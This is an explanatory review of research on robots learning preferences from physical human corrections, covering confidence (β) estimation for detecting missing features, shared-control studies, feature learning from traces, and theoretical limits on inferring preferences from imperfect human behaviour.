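The main experiment compared a robot using the fixed-confidence rule with one using the scaled update with an estimated β. The 12 participants were between 18 and 30, ten had a technical background, and none had used the arm before. Each worked with both robots in random order, without knowing how either learned.

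In two of the four tasks, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants watched the faulty path and then the path they should teach, practised once, and did two recorded rounds. In the tasks with a missing feature, the researchers also told them to correct any other unwanted changes.

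Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the features of the path the arm followed and those of the path it should have followed. They also measured the total distance the robot's weights moved during learning, which is greater when the robot keeps revising them back and forth.

| | Feature missing | Feature available |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
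| Distance travelled by the weights | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

In an example from the 2020 paper, a person keeps pushing the arm to hold a mug upright, but the robot only has a feature for distance from the table. Under the older fixed-confidence rule, the robot's weight on that distance swings back and forth and the arm's path oscillates. With an estimated β, the weight barely moves and the path stays smooth.

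The choice of learning rule affected the weights much more than it affected regret. By partial eta squared, it accounts for about 29% of the variance in the distance the weights travelled and 4% of the variance in regret. Part of the larger effect is expected, because a robot that updates its weights in smaller steps will usually move them less overall, so regret is better evidence that the behaviour improved.

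A robot could avoid all unintended learning by ignoring every push, so the results for available features matter too. The experiment did not include such a robot, but it would presumably have done badly when people corrected something it could represent. The estimating robot showed no sign of this problem. Bobu and colleagues conclude that it was "not inferior" to the older one, which is slightly too strong. They found no difference (p = 0.9991), but ruling out a meaningful loss would take a test with a stated margin.

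Participants also noticed significantly less unintended learning with the estimating robot, based on their seven-point ratings of statements such as "I had to undo corrections that I gave the robot." The statistic in both papers is F(1,7) = 9.15, p = 0.0046, but an F of 9.15 with those degrees of freedom gives a p-value of about 0.02. The other two survey results also have p-values that are too low for seven degrees of freedom, so the degrees of freedom are probably the misprint. Both p-values are below the usual 0.05 threshold.

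The robots did not differ significantly on those other two results, which were whether the robot had completed the task as the participant wanted (p = 0.348) and whether it had understood how she wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is expected if the method only prevents damage. When the robots have no feature for the cup's angle, a person can straighten the cup by hand, but neither robot can learn to keep it straight.

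### Conditions the experiment did not cover

The researchers told participants what to correct and chose the path they should guide the robot towards. This gave everyone the same standard, but it also removed much of what makes corrections hard to interpret at home, where people may want several things at once, change their minds or push without a clear aim. No participant taught the robot a preference of their own, so the study didn't test whether people would eventually get what they want from such a robot.

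The features people corrected in the calibration recordings also included the missing ones, height above the table and the angle of the cup. The experiment therefore did not test a concern its designers had failed to anticipate.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only simple motion planning with a few features and did not show how performance would degrade in harder cases. They also fixed the positions of the objects and the person and gave the robot full knowledge of them, so perception errors did not affect the results.

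### Shared control

The most direct later tests are of shared control, in which a person steers a robot remotely and the robot helps. Zurek and colleagues applied the estimate to shared control in a method they call Confidence-Aware Shared Autonomy (CASA). The person's share of control is 1/β, capped at 100%, using the β for the task that the robot calculates is most likely. When β is 4, the robot contributes three quarters of the movement, and when β is 1 or below, the person has full control.

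Eleven people steered a simulated JACO arm with a keyboard, because the pandemic ruled out work with the real one. They moved it to a goal on the robot's list, to one that was not, and through a pouring motion the robot had no model of. Zurek and colleagues compared CASA with no help and with an older method that gives more help as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal.

On the two unknown tasks, people pressed fewer keys with CASA than with the older method (p = 0.0005) and stayed closer to the intended path (p = 0.005). The older method often pulled them towards a known goal near their route. During pouring, this made the arm's movement look more efficient because the robot moved smoothly to the wrong place, which prevented people from pouring. CASA performed about as well as no help, the best one can expect from a robot that doesn't know the task. For the known goal, Zurek and colleagues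 ran a kind of test that the earlier study lacked and found CASA no worse than the older method within stated margins.

In *SARI*, Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022) obtained a much less favourable result at Virginia Tech. Ten people used a joystick to steer a real six-jointed UR10 arm through three kitchen tasks: dropping a lemon into a pan, pouring in soup and stirring the soup. They first poured with a robot that had learned only to drop the lemon, and first stirred with one that had learned the other two tasks. If the robot recognised that a task was unknown, it should have handed over control.

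On both unknown tasks, CASA kept the robot's share of control close to 60%, the cap the researchers had set so that people could always overrule the robot. It misidentified the new task as one it had learned, and people took significantly longer than they did without help. The researchers' own method, which checks whether the person's current behaviour resembles earlier recordings, gave much more control back to people. Nine of the ten participants preferred it.

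Jonnavittula and colleagues were testing a rival to CASA, and one comparison does not settle which method is better. The failure still matters because it occurred on a real arm, with people, in the situation CASA was designed for. The tasks may have contributed, since dropping the lemon and pouring the soup both involve picking something up and carrying it to the middle of the pan, so a movement towards the pan fits both. CASA also had to learn its cost functions from demonstrations, and their scale, which directly affects β, may also have contributed. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

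The same researchers also ran a pilot with one disabled person who uses a robot arm every day. Both methods reduced the time the participant spent steering. However, the robot had already learned both tasks used in the pilot, so the pilot did not test whether either method could recognise a new task.

### The cost of doubting a clumsy teacher

A robot that discounts inefficient pushes may also discount useful ones from people who are not good at pushing. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) tested the 2020 method under conditions that expose this problem. One of the researchers, Andrea Bajcsy, had helped develop that method. Twelve people corrected a seven-jointed Franka arm as it carried a cup past a plate and a pitcher of water. The robot had all the features it needed, so it could in principle explain every correction.

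StROL trains a neural network in advance on simulated clumsy teachers. The network adjusts the learning rule so that the robot learns the right weights from a wider range of pushes. With StROL, people spent significantly less time correcting the arm, and regret was lower than with the 2020 method or with the rule that updates one feature at a time. Under both alternatives, some participants kept correcting for a long time while regret stayed high, and others gave up after a few pushes. Mehta and colleagues note that a robot that learns only from nearly optimal pushes may learn nothing from a very noisy person.

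StROL had an advantage in the comparison because its training included the preferences that people would teach in two of the three tasks, information the other methods lacked. In simulations where the training preferences were wrong, StROL did no better than the 2020 method. No feature was missing, so the experiment did not test the benefit of doubting a push that the robot cannot explain. It does qualify the earlier finding that estimating β does no harm when the features are adequate. That finding came from 12 people correcting one fault at a time, whereas Mehta and colleagues asked people to teach three or four preferences at once.

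### Work since 2024

Recent studies have adapted the idea more than they have tested it. For example, Ngui and colleagues compared ways of learning new features and generated the training examples themselves. They plan a study with users.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) give each feature its own β and look for underspecified features, which are those the robot has but whose importance the demonstrations leave open. For example, a cup's distance from a laptop should vary little between demonstrations if the person attends to it, and a lot if she doesn't. The robot compares the observed variation with reference curves, as in the earlier work, but these curves come from simulated demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features, so nobody has to record and label human pushes.

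In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features, then asked for more demonstrations of the features it had identified as neglected. The objectives it learned were nearly as good as those of a robot that the researchers had told which features to ask about. Merker and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people and a real Franka arm, but in that study the robot always named the right feature, because they were testing whether naming it helps people teach. They therefore tested detection only with simulated people, and they assumed that every relevant feature was already on the robot's list.

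## When does the estimate mislead?

A robot that relies on β can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the robot treats a correction as unexplained even though its objective space contains what the person wants, so it is slow to learn. In a miss, the person wants something outside the space but the correction looks well explained anyway, so the robot learns something the person didn't intend.

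A robot cannot always tell from a single push whether the person aimed poorly or cares about a feature it lacks. Suppose a robot with seven joints measures only height, and λ, the price of effort, is 1. A push is then a list of seven torques, and one direction lowers the arm most efficiently. If a push of unit strength makes an angle φ with this direction, the wasted squared effort is sin²φ, so β = 7/(2 sin²φ). At 26 degrees, β is about 18. A person who wants the arm lower but aims 26 degrees off produces this value. So does a person who aims perfectly at a feature the robot lacks, if the best direction for that feature is 26 degrees from the best direction for height. The robot has to treat both pushes the same way, so it misjudges the second person if it accepts pushes with a β of 18 and the first if it rejects them.

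### False alarms from ordinary human behaviour

The same error in aim lowers β more when the push is stronger. If a person pushes twice as hard as in the example, 30 degrees off the best direction, β is 3.5, slightly below the typical value for a unit push in a random direction.

The formula also assumes that the person could have made the gentler push that the robot compares with hers. But a chair may be in her way, or she may be able to reach the arm from only one side. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person has. This error can shift the robot's conclusions strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

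Some human errors are systematic, and these don't always lower the estimated β. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a simulated person on a grid plans at most four steps ahead. She walks to the reward at the bottom because she cannot see the one at the top. A robot that assumes noisy rationality infers that the bottom reward is nearly as good as the top one, or better. In tests on random decision problems and a simulated car, wrongly assuming noisy rationality harmed the inference far more than the biases did. The robot in these tests had a fixed β of 10, but estimating β would not necessarily have helped. In the grid example, the person's walk is an efficient way to reach the bottom reward, so it fits the wrong preference well.

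A feature can also measure the right thing in a different way than people do. The participants who lowered the cup gradually looked careless to a robot that added up the cup's height along the whole path. Or the person may not be paying attention to a feature. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) contrasts methods that treat poor teaching as uniform noise with those that look for local failures, such as a feature that nobody taught properly. Merker and colleagues object that measuring misspecification does not by itself identify which features the teaching left undetermined.

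The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common missing features are. Suppose a robot flags 90% of pushes that concern a missing feature and 20% of those that don't. If the two kinds are equally common, 82% of its alarms are correct. If only one push in twenty concerns a missing feature, the figure falls to 19%. Bobu and colleagues give the two kinds equal prior probability, which suits a laboratory study with both kinds of task. In a home where the robot's features are mostly adequate, the same prior would make the robot overestimate the chance that a feature is missing.

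### Preferences and errors in the same behaviour

Bobu and colleagues concede that their method cannot distinguish a wrong objective space from a wrong model of how people choose. The problem extends beyond their formula. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it.

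Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R). To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Even so, for any behaviour π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

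A robot acting on her behalf could incur a severe loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result that, whatever the robot does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible. Observing her cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with her behaviour.

One might expect a preference for simple explanations to eliminate such strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd accounts are about as simple as any account that fits:

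- She wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- All she wants is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing what she does, and she fails at every step.

Favoring the simplest explanation does not determine even the sign of a person's preferences. Putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner reverses the preferences but predicts the same behavior, and it adds almost nothing to the program. The noisily rational model has the same symmetry. Its probabilities depend only on the product of β and θ, so a person who wants the cup low and has a β of 5 behaves exactly like one who wants it high and has a β of −5. Bobu and colleagues exclude the second case by requiring β to be zero or more, which is a very reasonable assumption but one that no recording of pushes could confirm.

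Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that specifying biases such as anchoring takes a lot of information, that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that nobody has found a simple way to separate preferences from biases. These arguments make it plausible that the sensible account is long. But human behaviour is complex too, and the sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it.

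Simplicity works well in physics, even though a similar argument would seem to apply there, because a theory with no real laws could fit every event by listing them all. But the comparison has limits. Someone who only wants to predict behaviour can use any account that fits, because they all predict the same actions, but a robot that has to act on a person's behalf needs to know which part of the account is the preference.

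Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's preferences or rationality that cannot be learned from observation. The calibration recordings partly fill this role for the robot arm, because their labels come from the researchers' instructions and not from the pushes. The robot can use what it learned from them later if people push at home roughly as they did in the laboratory. The method can therefore still work, but the theorem shows that it needs the calibration and the model of human choice to tell a clumsy person from a missing objective, and that observing more uninstructed pushes cannot replace them.

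### How wrong can the model of people be?

A practical robot gets around the theorem by assuming a particular kind of planner, usually a noisily rational one. This assumption is false, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out how much damage it does when the learner has unlimited data.

They first show that a learner that assumes noisy rationality still finds the optimal behaviour if the person takes every action with some probability and takes the best actions most often. Her mistakes don't have to follow the noisy-rationality formula. The guarantee fails if a bias makes a worse action her most common choice.

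A robot often also needs to rank the options below the best one, for example when an obstacle blocks the best path. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the complete ranking, the model tolerates only one error, a wrong value of β. It does not tolerate a wrong discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, or a wrong account of how actions change the world. The robot arm's rule for bending the planned path in the direction of a push is an assumption about how actions change the world.

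These results require an exactly correct ranking, though Skalse and Abate suggested in 2022 that small errors would presumably lead to similar rankings. But their later paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), uses a measure of the distance between reward functions and finds that none of the standard models is robust to arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour. Slight errors in the discount rate or the dynamics can also cause large errors in the reward.

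Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. They show that when actions are continuous, as pushes are, for any data set there is a human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but leads the learner to a reward whose squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the probabilities at exactly the actions in the data set and not at nearly identical ones, and real people are unlikely to behave that way.

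They then assume that the logarithm of the probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward weights. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight grows must not become attractive again as the weight grows further. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real person and the model,

where c measures how strongly the function curves and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler kind. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, but in their experiments on grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, small errors in the human model did not produce large errors in the reward. This also held for a bias they derived from real human demonstrations.

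Dragan, who worked on both this analysis and the β method, took a similarly mixed view in her talk *Optimized Misalignment* (2023). She called the noisily rational model "completely wrong" but sometimes useful. She thought the concavity assumption was probably false of people too, though nearly true, and that better models of people would probably lead to better rewards.

The positive results give some assurance when the person is clumsy or biased, but none when a feature is missing. Hong and colleagues assume that some setting of the weights represents the true reward, and Skalse and Abate assume that the true reward belongs to the set the learner considers. Skalse and Abate also note that restricting the rewards can remove the cases that make a model fail, so an arm with three features may be safer than their general negative results suggest. They assume that the behaviour never looks impossible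 under the learner's model, so their theorems describe misses, in which the learner finds a perfect fit and is wrong.

### Known features that absorb a correction

The robot can fail to detect a missing feature when a known one changes with it. This happened with the demonstrations that kept a cup away from people's bodies and also happened to keep it away from a laptop. The formula for β shows how close the two features have to be. Suppose a person makes a perfectly efficient unit push for the missing feature, and let c be the cosine of the angle between the best directions for the missing and known features. The wasted effort is then 1 − c², so β = 7/(2(1 − c²)).

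| Cosine between the two directions | β for the known feature |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 176 |

A push with a cosine of 0.5 looks almost random to the robot, but at 0.99 the robot takes the person for an expert and learns the wrong thing from her. The more skilful she is, the more convincing the mistake becomes, because her pushes contain less of the clumsiness that would lower β.

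The mistake may do no harm until the layout of the room changes. If somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, a robot that has learned to avoid the laptop may carry the coffee closer to the person.

### Objective spaces that can explain almost anything

Giving the robot more features makes it less likely that one is missing, but also makes a missing one harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem and describe it in words. The derivation below starts from their formula but does not appear in their papers.

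For a small push u, the changes in the features are roughly linear, so ΔΦ ≈ Ju. Each row of the matrix J lists the effects of the joint torques on one feature. The push is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one in the space spanned by the rows of J, which produces all the changes in the features, and one that changes no known feature. Removing the second part leaves u\*, the gentlest push with the same effect on the known features. By Pythagoras' theorem, |u|² − |u\*|² is the squared length of the second part.

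If a unit push points in a random direction, each of k perpendicular directions contains 1/k of its squared length on average. With d independent features, the average wasted share is (k − d)/k. Putting this into the formula with λ = 1 gives

β = k² / (2(k − d)).

For a seven-jointed arm, the results are:

| Independent features | Average share wasted | β at that share | Random pushes with β of 70 or more |
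|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6/7 | 4.1 | 0.004% |
| 3 | 4/7 | 6.1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1/7 | 24.5 | 41% |
| 7 | 0 | No bound | 100% |

A β of 70 means that only 5% of the squared effort was wasted. Random pushes, which aren't meant to teach the robot anything, can look that efficient too. About one in 25,000 does with one known feature, two in five do with six, and all of them look perfectly efficient with seven.

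Part of this increase comes from the k in the numerator. If the comparison pushes must produce exactly the same features, only k − d directions remain free, and replacing k with k − d keeps β at 3.5 at the average share for any d below seven. This would be a sensible repair, but it would not restore the lost evidence. With six features, the robot would judge the whole push by its waste in the one remaining direction, and a random push can easily have little waste there. As a result, 16% of random pushes would still reach a β of 70, compared with about one in 40,000 for a single feature.

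Only independent features count, so two measures of nearly the same thing add little. A whole demonstration also contains many more numbers than a push, so a robot would need a much richer space to explain every possible demonstration. In the extreme case, where the learner allows every possible reward function, Skalse and Abate's 2022 analysis shows that noisy rationality can exactly reproduce any behaviour that gives every action some probability. Such a learner could find a reward function that explains a person who acts at random, and no behaviour of this kind would ever look unexplained.

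Bobu and colleagues avoid the problem with single pushes by testing each feature separately, but each added feature is another chance to wrongly accept an unexplained push. If each test wrongly accepts 5% of unexplained pushes, and the tests are independent, at least one of 20 features will accept a given unexplained push with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The robot would then change the weight on that feature. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each test could wrongly accept only about 0.26%, and a test that strict would also reject many pushes that the robot should learn from.

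Testing each feature separately also penalises people who correct two things at once. Suppose a diagonal push moves the arm one unit down and one unit away from a laptop, and the robot measures both height and distance from the laptop. The sideways motion counts as wasted effort in the height test, as does the downward motion in the laptop test. Each feature therefore gets a β of 3.5, although the two together explain the push completely. This may be one reason the method did poorly when Mehta and colleagues asked people to teach three or four preferences at once.

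### More data and more varied data

Several corrections together can reveal that an agent's objective space is wrong, even when one alone cannot. Bobu and colleagues argue that although each correction may fit some objective in the space, eventually no single objective will explain them all. This works only if the corrections come from different situations.

Suppose a person wants the cup kept away from her body, but the robot's objective includes only distance from the laptop. In the first layout, the path that avoids her body also avoids the laptop. In the second, it passes close to the laptop. Each layout has two possible paths, and the robot's objective gives a penalty of 0 to the one that avoids the laptop and 1 to the other. The robot starts with equal probabilities for β = 0, 1 and 10. After ten demonstrations in the first layout, it gives β = 10 a probability of 96% and infers with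 high confidence that she cares about the laptop. After five demonstrations in each layout, the probability of β = 10 is close to zero and that of β = 0 is 77%. Both sets contain ten demonstrations, but only the varied set exposes the missing feature.

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose models are all wrong settles on the closest one. Which model is closest depends on the mix of situations. If nine demonstrations in ten come from the first layout and β can take any value, the estimate settles at the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. At that value, the model predicts that she avoids the laptop 90% of the time, which is correct on average. More demonstrations in the same proportions would make the robot more certain of 2.2 but bring it no closer to her real objective.

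The faster method for pushes gains much less from varied pushes. It estimates β separately for each push, without reference to θ, so it never checks whether one set of weights could explain several pushes together. If a person pushes the arm straight down and later pushes it straight up from the same planned path, both pushes look efficient and get a high β. The conflict between them would be good evidence that something is missing from the objective space, but the robot only moves the weight on height back and forth.

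Variety also does more to prevent misses than false alarms. Random errors in aim tend to cancel out over many pushes, so the robot can still find the right objective, but β stays low. Systematic errors do not cancel out, and in Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, an observer who knows how a person behaves in every situation still cannot tell her biases from her preferences.

### Checking the model's predictions

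Statisticians can also test a model without an alternative to compare it with. George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need one procedure for estimating a model's parameters and another for criticising the model as a whole. In 2013, Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi defended a similar view of Bayesian practice. They recommended simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether the real data look like the simulations. If they differ in some important respect, the model needs revision, even if its posterior probability is high. This check doesn't require a probability for "none of these", which is hard to justify.

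A robot could check its model by drawing values of θ and β from its current belief, simulating people who push accordingly, and comparing their pushes with the real ones. Wasted effort would be a poor measure to compare, because the robot has already fitted β to it. At the best-fitting β, simulated people waste as much effort on average as the real person did, so the model passes even if it lacks the feature that person cares about.

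The direction of the wasted part of each push, the part that changes no known feature, is more promising evidence. These parts should point in different directions if the person is merely clumsy, but should tend to agree if she keeps trying to protect something the robot can't measure. The average of ten such parts, each of unit length, has a length of about 0.3 if the directions are random and 1 if the directions are all the same. Bobu and colleagues' estimate of β misses this evidence because it uses only the length of the wasted part.

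An even simpler check would use the calibration recordings to flag any push whose β is lower than that of 95% of the recorded pushes that the robot's features explained. For people who push like the participants, the false-alarm rate would be about 5%, and designers wouldn't have to guess in advance what unexplained pushes look like. It is unknown what share of missing features this check would catch, but the rich objective spaces described above would lower that share.

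A failed check shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but the fault could lie with either the objectives or the account of human error. If a person's pushes always drifted to the right because of how she stands, their wasted parts would point the same way, just as they would if she were protecting something on her left. Asking her why would provide information that the pushes don't contain.

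## What can the agent do with a correction it cannot explain?

Bobu and colleagues' 2020 paper lists three things a robot can do with a correction it cannot explain. A robot that shares a task with somebody, such as carrying an object, can stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every objective. An assistive robot can ignore the push and carry on. A robot with a suitable planner can keep its uncertainty about θ and β and choose the path that looks best on average. A fourth option is to comply with the push but leave the objective unchanged.

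A low β does not determine which of these options is best. Suppose a robot judges that there is a 20% chance that a person is protecting something the robot cannot measure, and an 80% chance that she bumped into the robot by accident. These numbers are invented.

| Response | Cost if she is protecting something | Cost if it was an accident | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the push | 100 | 0 | 20 |
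| Stop and ask | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Comply without learning | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Here the robot should ask. If the possible harm were 5 instead of 100, ignoring the push would have an expected loss of 1 and would be the best choice. If the arm were holding a pan of hot oil, and stopping in mid-air caused a loss of 30, complying would be best. β could be the same in all three cases, and the robot cannot calculate the 100 from its own objective, because the harm concerns something the objective leaves out. Somebody has to decide in advance how careful the robot should be about harms it can't represent.

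### When each response does harm

If the robot plans with the uncertainty, a push that gets a β of zero under every objective leaves the plan unchanged, just as if the robot had ignored it. Bobu and colleagues also suggest weighting each objective's cost by its β, so that the robot prioritizes the parts of the task it is most certain about. This doesn't help with a missing feature, because if β is equally low under every objective, the weighting multiplies the expected cost of every path by the same number and the robot still picks the same path. A full treatment would make θ and β hidden parts of the situation and let the robot weigh the benefit of learning more about them, but Bobu and colleagues note that this is computationally intractable for large, real-world problems. The robot would also value only information about objectives it can already represent.

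Discarding the push is safe if it was an accident. If it was deliberate, the woman at the table has to keep holding the arm away from her body, because it returns to its old path as soon as she lets go. The corrections a robot discards may also be the ones that matter most. Designers give a robot the features they can foresee, so an unexplained correction could be about anything they did not foresee, from an unusual preference for where a cup goes to a child reaching across the table. β also drops as people push harder, so a robot that discards low-β pushes would be more likely to discard a panicked shove than a gentle nudge.

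An agent can comply with a push without knowing why the person pushed. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) reviews control methods that work this way. When a person applies a large force, the robot arm reduces its own effort so that she can move it freely. It can also pause, move away from her or follow her motion. These responses protect people in the moment, but the robot later repeats its mistake and she has to step in again. Complying is harmful when the push was an accident, when it came from a toddler, or when it would carry coffee over a laptop that the robot already avoids. A designer can build compliance in as a reflex, but it is harder to say whether an agent that plans for itself has a reason to comply.

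Stopping to ask takes up the person's time, and most alarms may be false in a home where features are rarely missing. The arm may also stop in a bad place. The robot may also be unable to use the answer. If somebody tells a robot with three features that she is worried about her laptop, the robot still has no way to measure the distance to the laptop.

### Teaching a missing feature

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which dates from 2020, gives the robot a way to acquire that measurement. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) describe it most fully in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot estimates β from the start of the push. If the estimate is below 0.1, a threshold the researchers chose without much tuning, the robot pauses and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

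Bobu and colleagues teach the robot a feature by asking a person for feature traces, which are movements that start where the feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and guides it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in several directions and from different heights. She could instead score the arm in many positions, but people are poor at giving consistent scores, and the robot would need a great many of them.

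A trace contains no scores, only an order. Each position should have a higher feature value than all the later ones. A trace of 31 positions, the average length in their experiments, therefore gives 465 ordered pairs, and ten such traces give 4,650. A small neural network φ takes in the positions of the robot's joints and the objects, and learns to reproduce the order. For an earlier position s and a later one s′, it gives the probability that s has the higher value as

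P(s > s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

Training minimises −log P over all the pairs. If the network gives both positions the same value, the penalty is 0.69. If it values the earlier position 2 higher, the penalty drops to 0.13, and if it values it 2 lower, the penalty rises to 2.13.

The order within each trace does not show how two traces compare, since one could run from 10 down to 8 and another from 3 down to 1. A further penalty pushes all the starting positions towards one value and all the end positions towards another. For two starting positions, this penalty is −log P − log(1 − P), which is smallest at P = 0.5, when the network rates both as equally likely to have the higher value. Ten traces provide only 90 pairs of starting or end positions, so Bobu and colleagues copy each pair five times and multiply its penalty by ten. If a trace starts or ends partway along the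 scale, the person can give that position as a percentage.

The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero. It can now use the push that triggered the lesson, which it couldn't explain before, as evidence for how much weight the feature should get. In the published version, the lesson takes place immediately while the task waits, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A robot could comply with the push, record it, and ask for the traces when it is no longer busy.

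### How well the lessons work

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed JACO arm with six features, such as height above the table, tilt of the cup, and closeness to a person, which counted more in front of the person than at the side. An expert taught each feature. The researchers then compared the learned features with the true ones at 10,000 positions spread over the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The learned version of the hardest feature, which penalised passing over or between two objects, had roughly the right shape but lacked the detail.

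The network learned poorly when its inputs included both positions and orientations, because it picked up accidental correlations between them. The researchers therefore trained it on one or the other. A heuristic that automatically chose which to use was right about 85% of the time.

The main comparison was between FERL and a neural network that learned the whole objective directly from demonstrations and raw positions, without learning the missing feature separately. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. The network also received the two known features, and its demonstrations were about twice as long as FERL's traces. FERL's objective was closer to the true one for every amount of data (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001), and it kept improving with more traces, while the network showed no such trend up to ten demonstrations. By partial eta squared, the choice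 of method accounts for about 36% of the variance in the objective's error, but only about 2% of the variance in the quality of the resulting paths (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). Many different objectives lead to similar paths between two given points, so an error in the objective often has no visible effect until the situation changes.

The researchers also had 12 people teach three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. The features these users taught were much closer in quality to the expert's than to those of untrained networks. When one feature was missing, FERL with the users' cruder features still beat the rival method, even though the rival method learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When the robot had to build its whole objective from several of the users' features, FERL's advantage was no longer reliable.

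These experiments measure how well a robot learns a feature once it knows that one is missing. The researchers chose the feature to withhold and described each feature to participants before the lesson. In the original paper, Bobu and colleagues note that they have not yet tested whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly, such as one that led them to push the arm by instinct. Some concerns may also be too abstract to teach this way. For example, it is not obvious where an arm should start and end to demonstrate comfort.

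The robot must also decide whether to keep what it has learned, since a badly taught feature may be worse than none. Bobu and colleagues leave this open but suggest checking whether the enlarged set of features explains the person's input. The original push would be a fair test, because the robot did not use it to train the feature. If β stays low with the new feature included, the feature does not capture what the person was correcting. A rise in β is weaker evidence that it does, since each additional feature is another chance to explain a push by accident.

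Mehta and Losey's method needs no predefined features, though it can use known ones as additional inputs. They train several neural networks to score the path a person demonstrated or corrected higher than slightly altered versions of it. In their experiments, the robot learned more accurately than with existing methods, especially when the task was new or unexpected. But a network flexible enough to fit almost any correction would rarely produce a low β, so this approach loses much of the warning that something is missing. It also has to learn everything at once from demonstrations and corrections, the difficulty that led Bobu and colleagues to use traces.

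### Asking about a neglected feature

A robot that has the right feature can still lack evidence about its weight. Merker and colleagues call their method for such underspecified, or neglected, features Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. With a separate β for each feature, and written with rewards, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁Φ₁ + β₂θ₂Φ₂ + … ).

If β for the laptop is zero, the laptop's weight drops out of the formula. The demonstrations are then equally probable whether the person cares a great deal about the laptop or not at all, so more demonstrations of the same kind would not help the agent tell which is true.

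The robot detects neglected features from how much they vary across the demonstrations. Suppose the observed variation in the cup's distance from the laptop is 20 times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it. If the robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, it ends up assigning about 95% probability to the person having ignored the laptop. Merker and colleagues compare every possible set of neglected features, but they treat variation in different features as independent. If the prior also treats the features as independent, the most probable set consists of the features that each look neglected on their own.

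The robot then fills in a template sentence, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations. It learns from both batches. For the first, it gives the neglected feature a low β and the other features a high one. For the second, it does the reverse, because it assumes the person concentrated on the feature it asked about.

In simulation, a JACO arm carried coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot had four features and could request up to five demonstrations beyond the first ten. It learned the objective faster than robots that asked about random features, no matter which single feature the first ten demonstrations had neglected. When they had neglected two features, it still learned faster, by an amount that depended on the pair. When they had neglected height above the table, the robot still performed well from the start, because paths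 that did well on the other three features happened to do well on height too.

Merker and colleagues compared three ways of asking for demonstrations in a test with 12 people and a real Franka arm. They measured the change in reward on a scale where 1 is the difference in reward between the best and worst test paths.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
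| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 |
| Showed the path it currently thought best | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than each alternative (p < 0.001), but the gain was only about 2% of the scale and depended on how the robot interpreted the new demonstrations. When the researchers removed the separate β values, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When they applied those values in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The question therefore helped mainly by telling the robot which features it could assume the person was attending to. Most people said they had emphasised the feature that the robot named, whereas those who watched its path often misjudged what it had failed to learn. But naming the feature did not significantly reduce their workload, and as many participants preferred watching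 the path as preferred the explanation.

This method searches only the features the robot already has, so it cannot discover a missing one. A robot without a measure of distance to people would examine its other features, might find them all well taught, and would then have nothing to ask. The method can also overlook a neglected feature on the list. If the laptop stands in the far corner during every demonstration, its distance from the cup hardly varies, even if no one is thinking about that distance.

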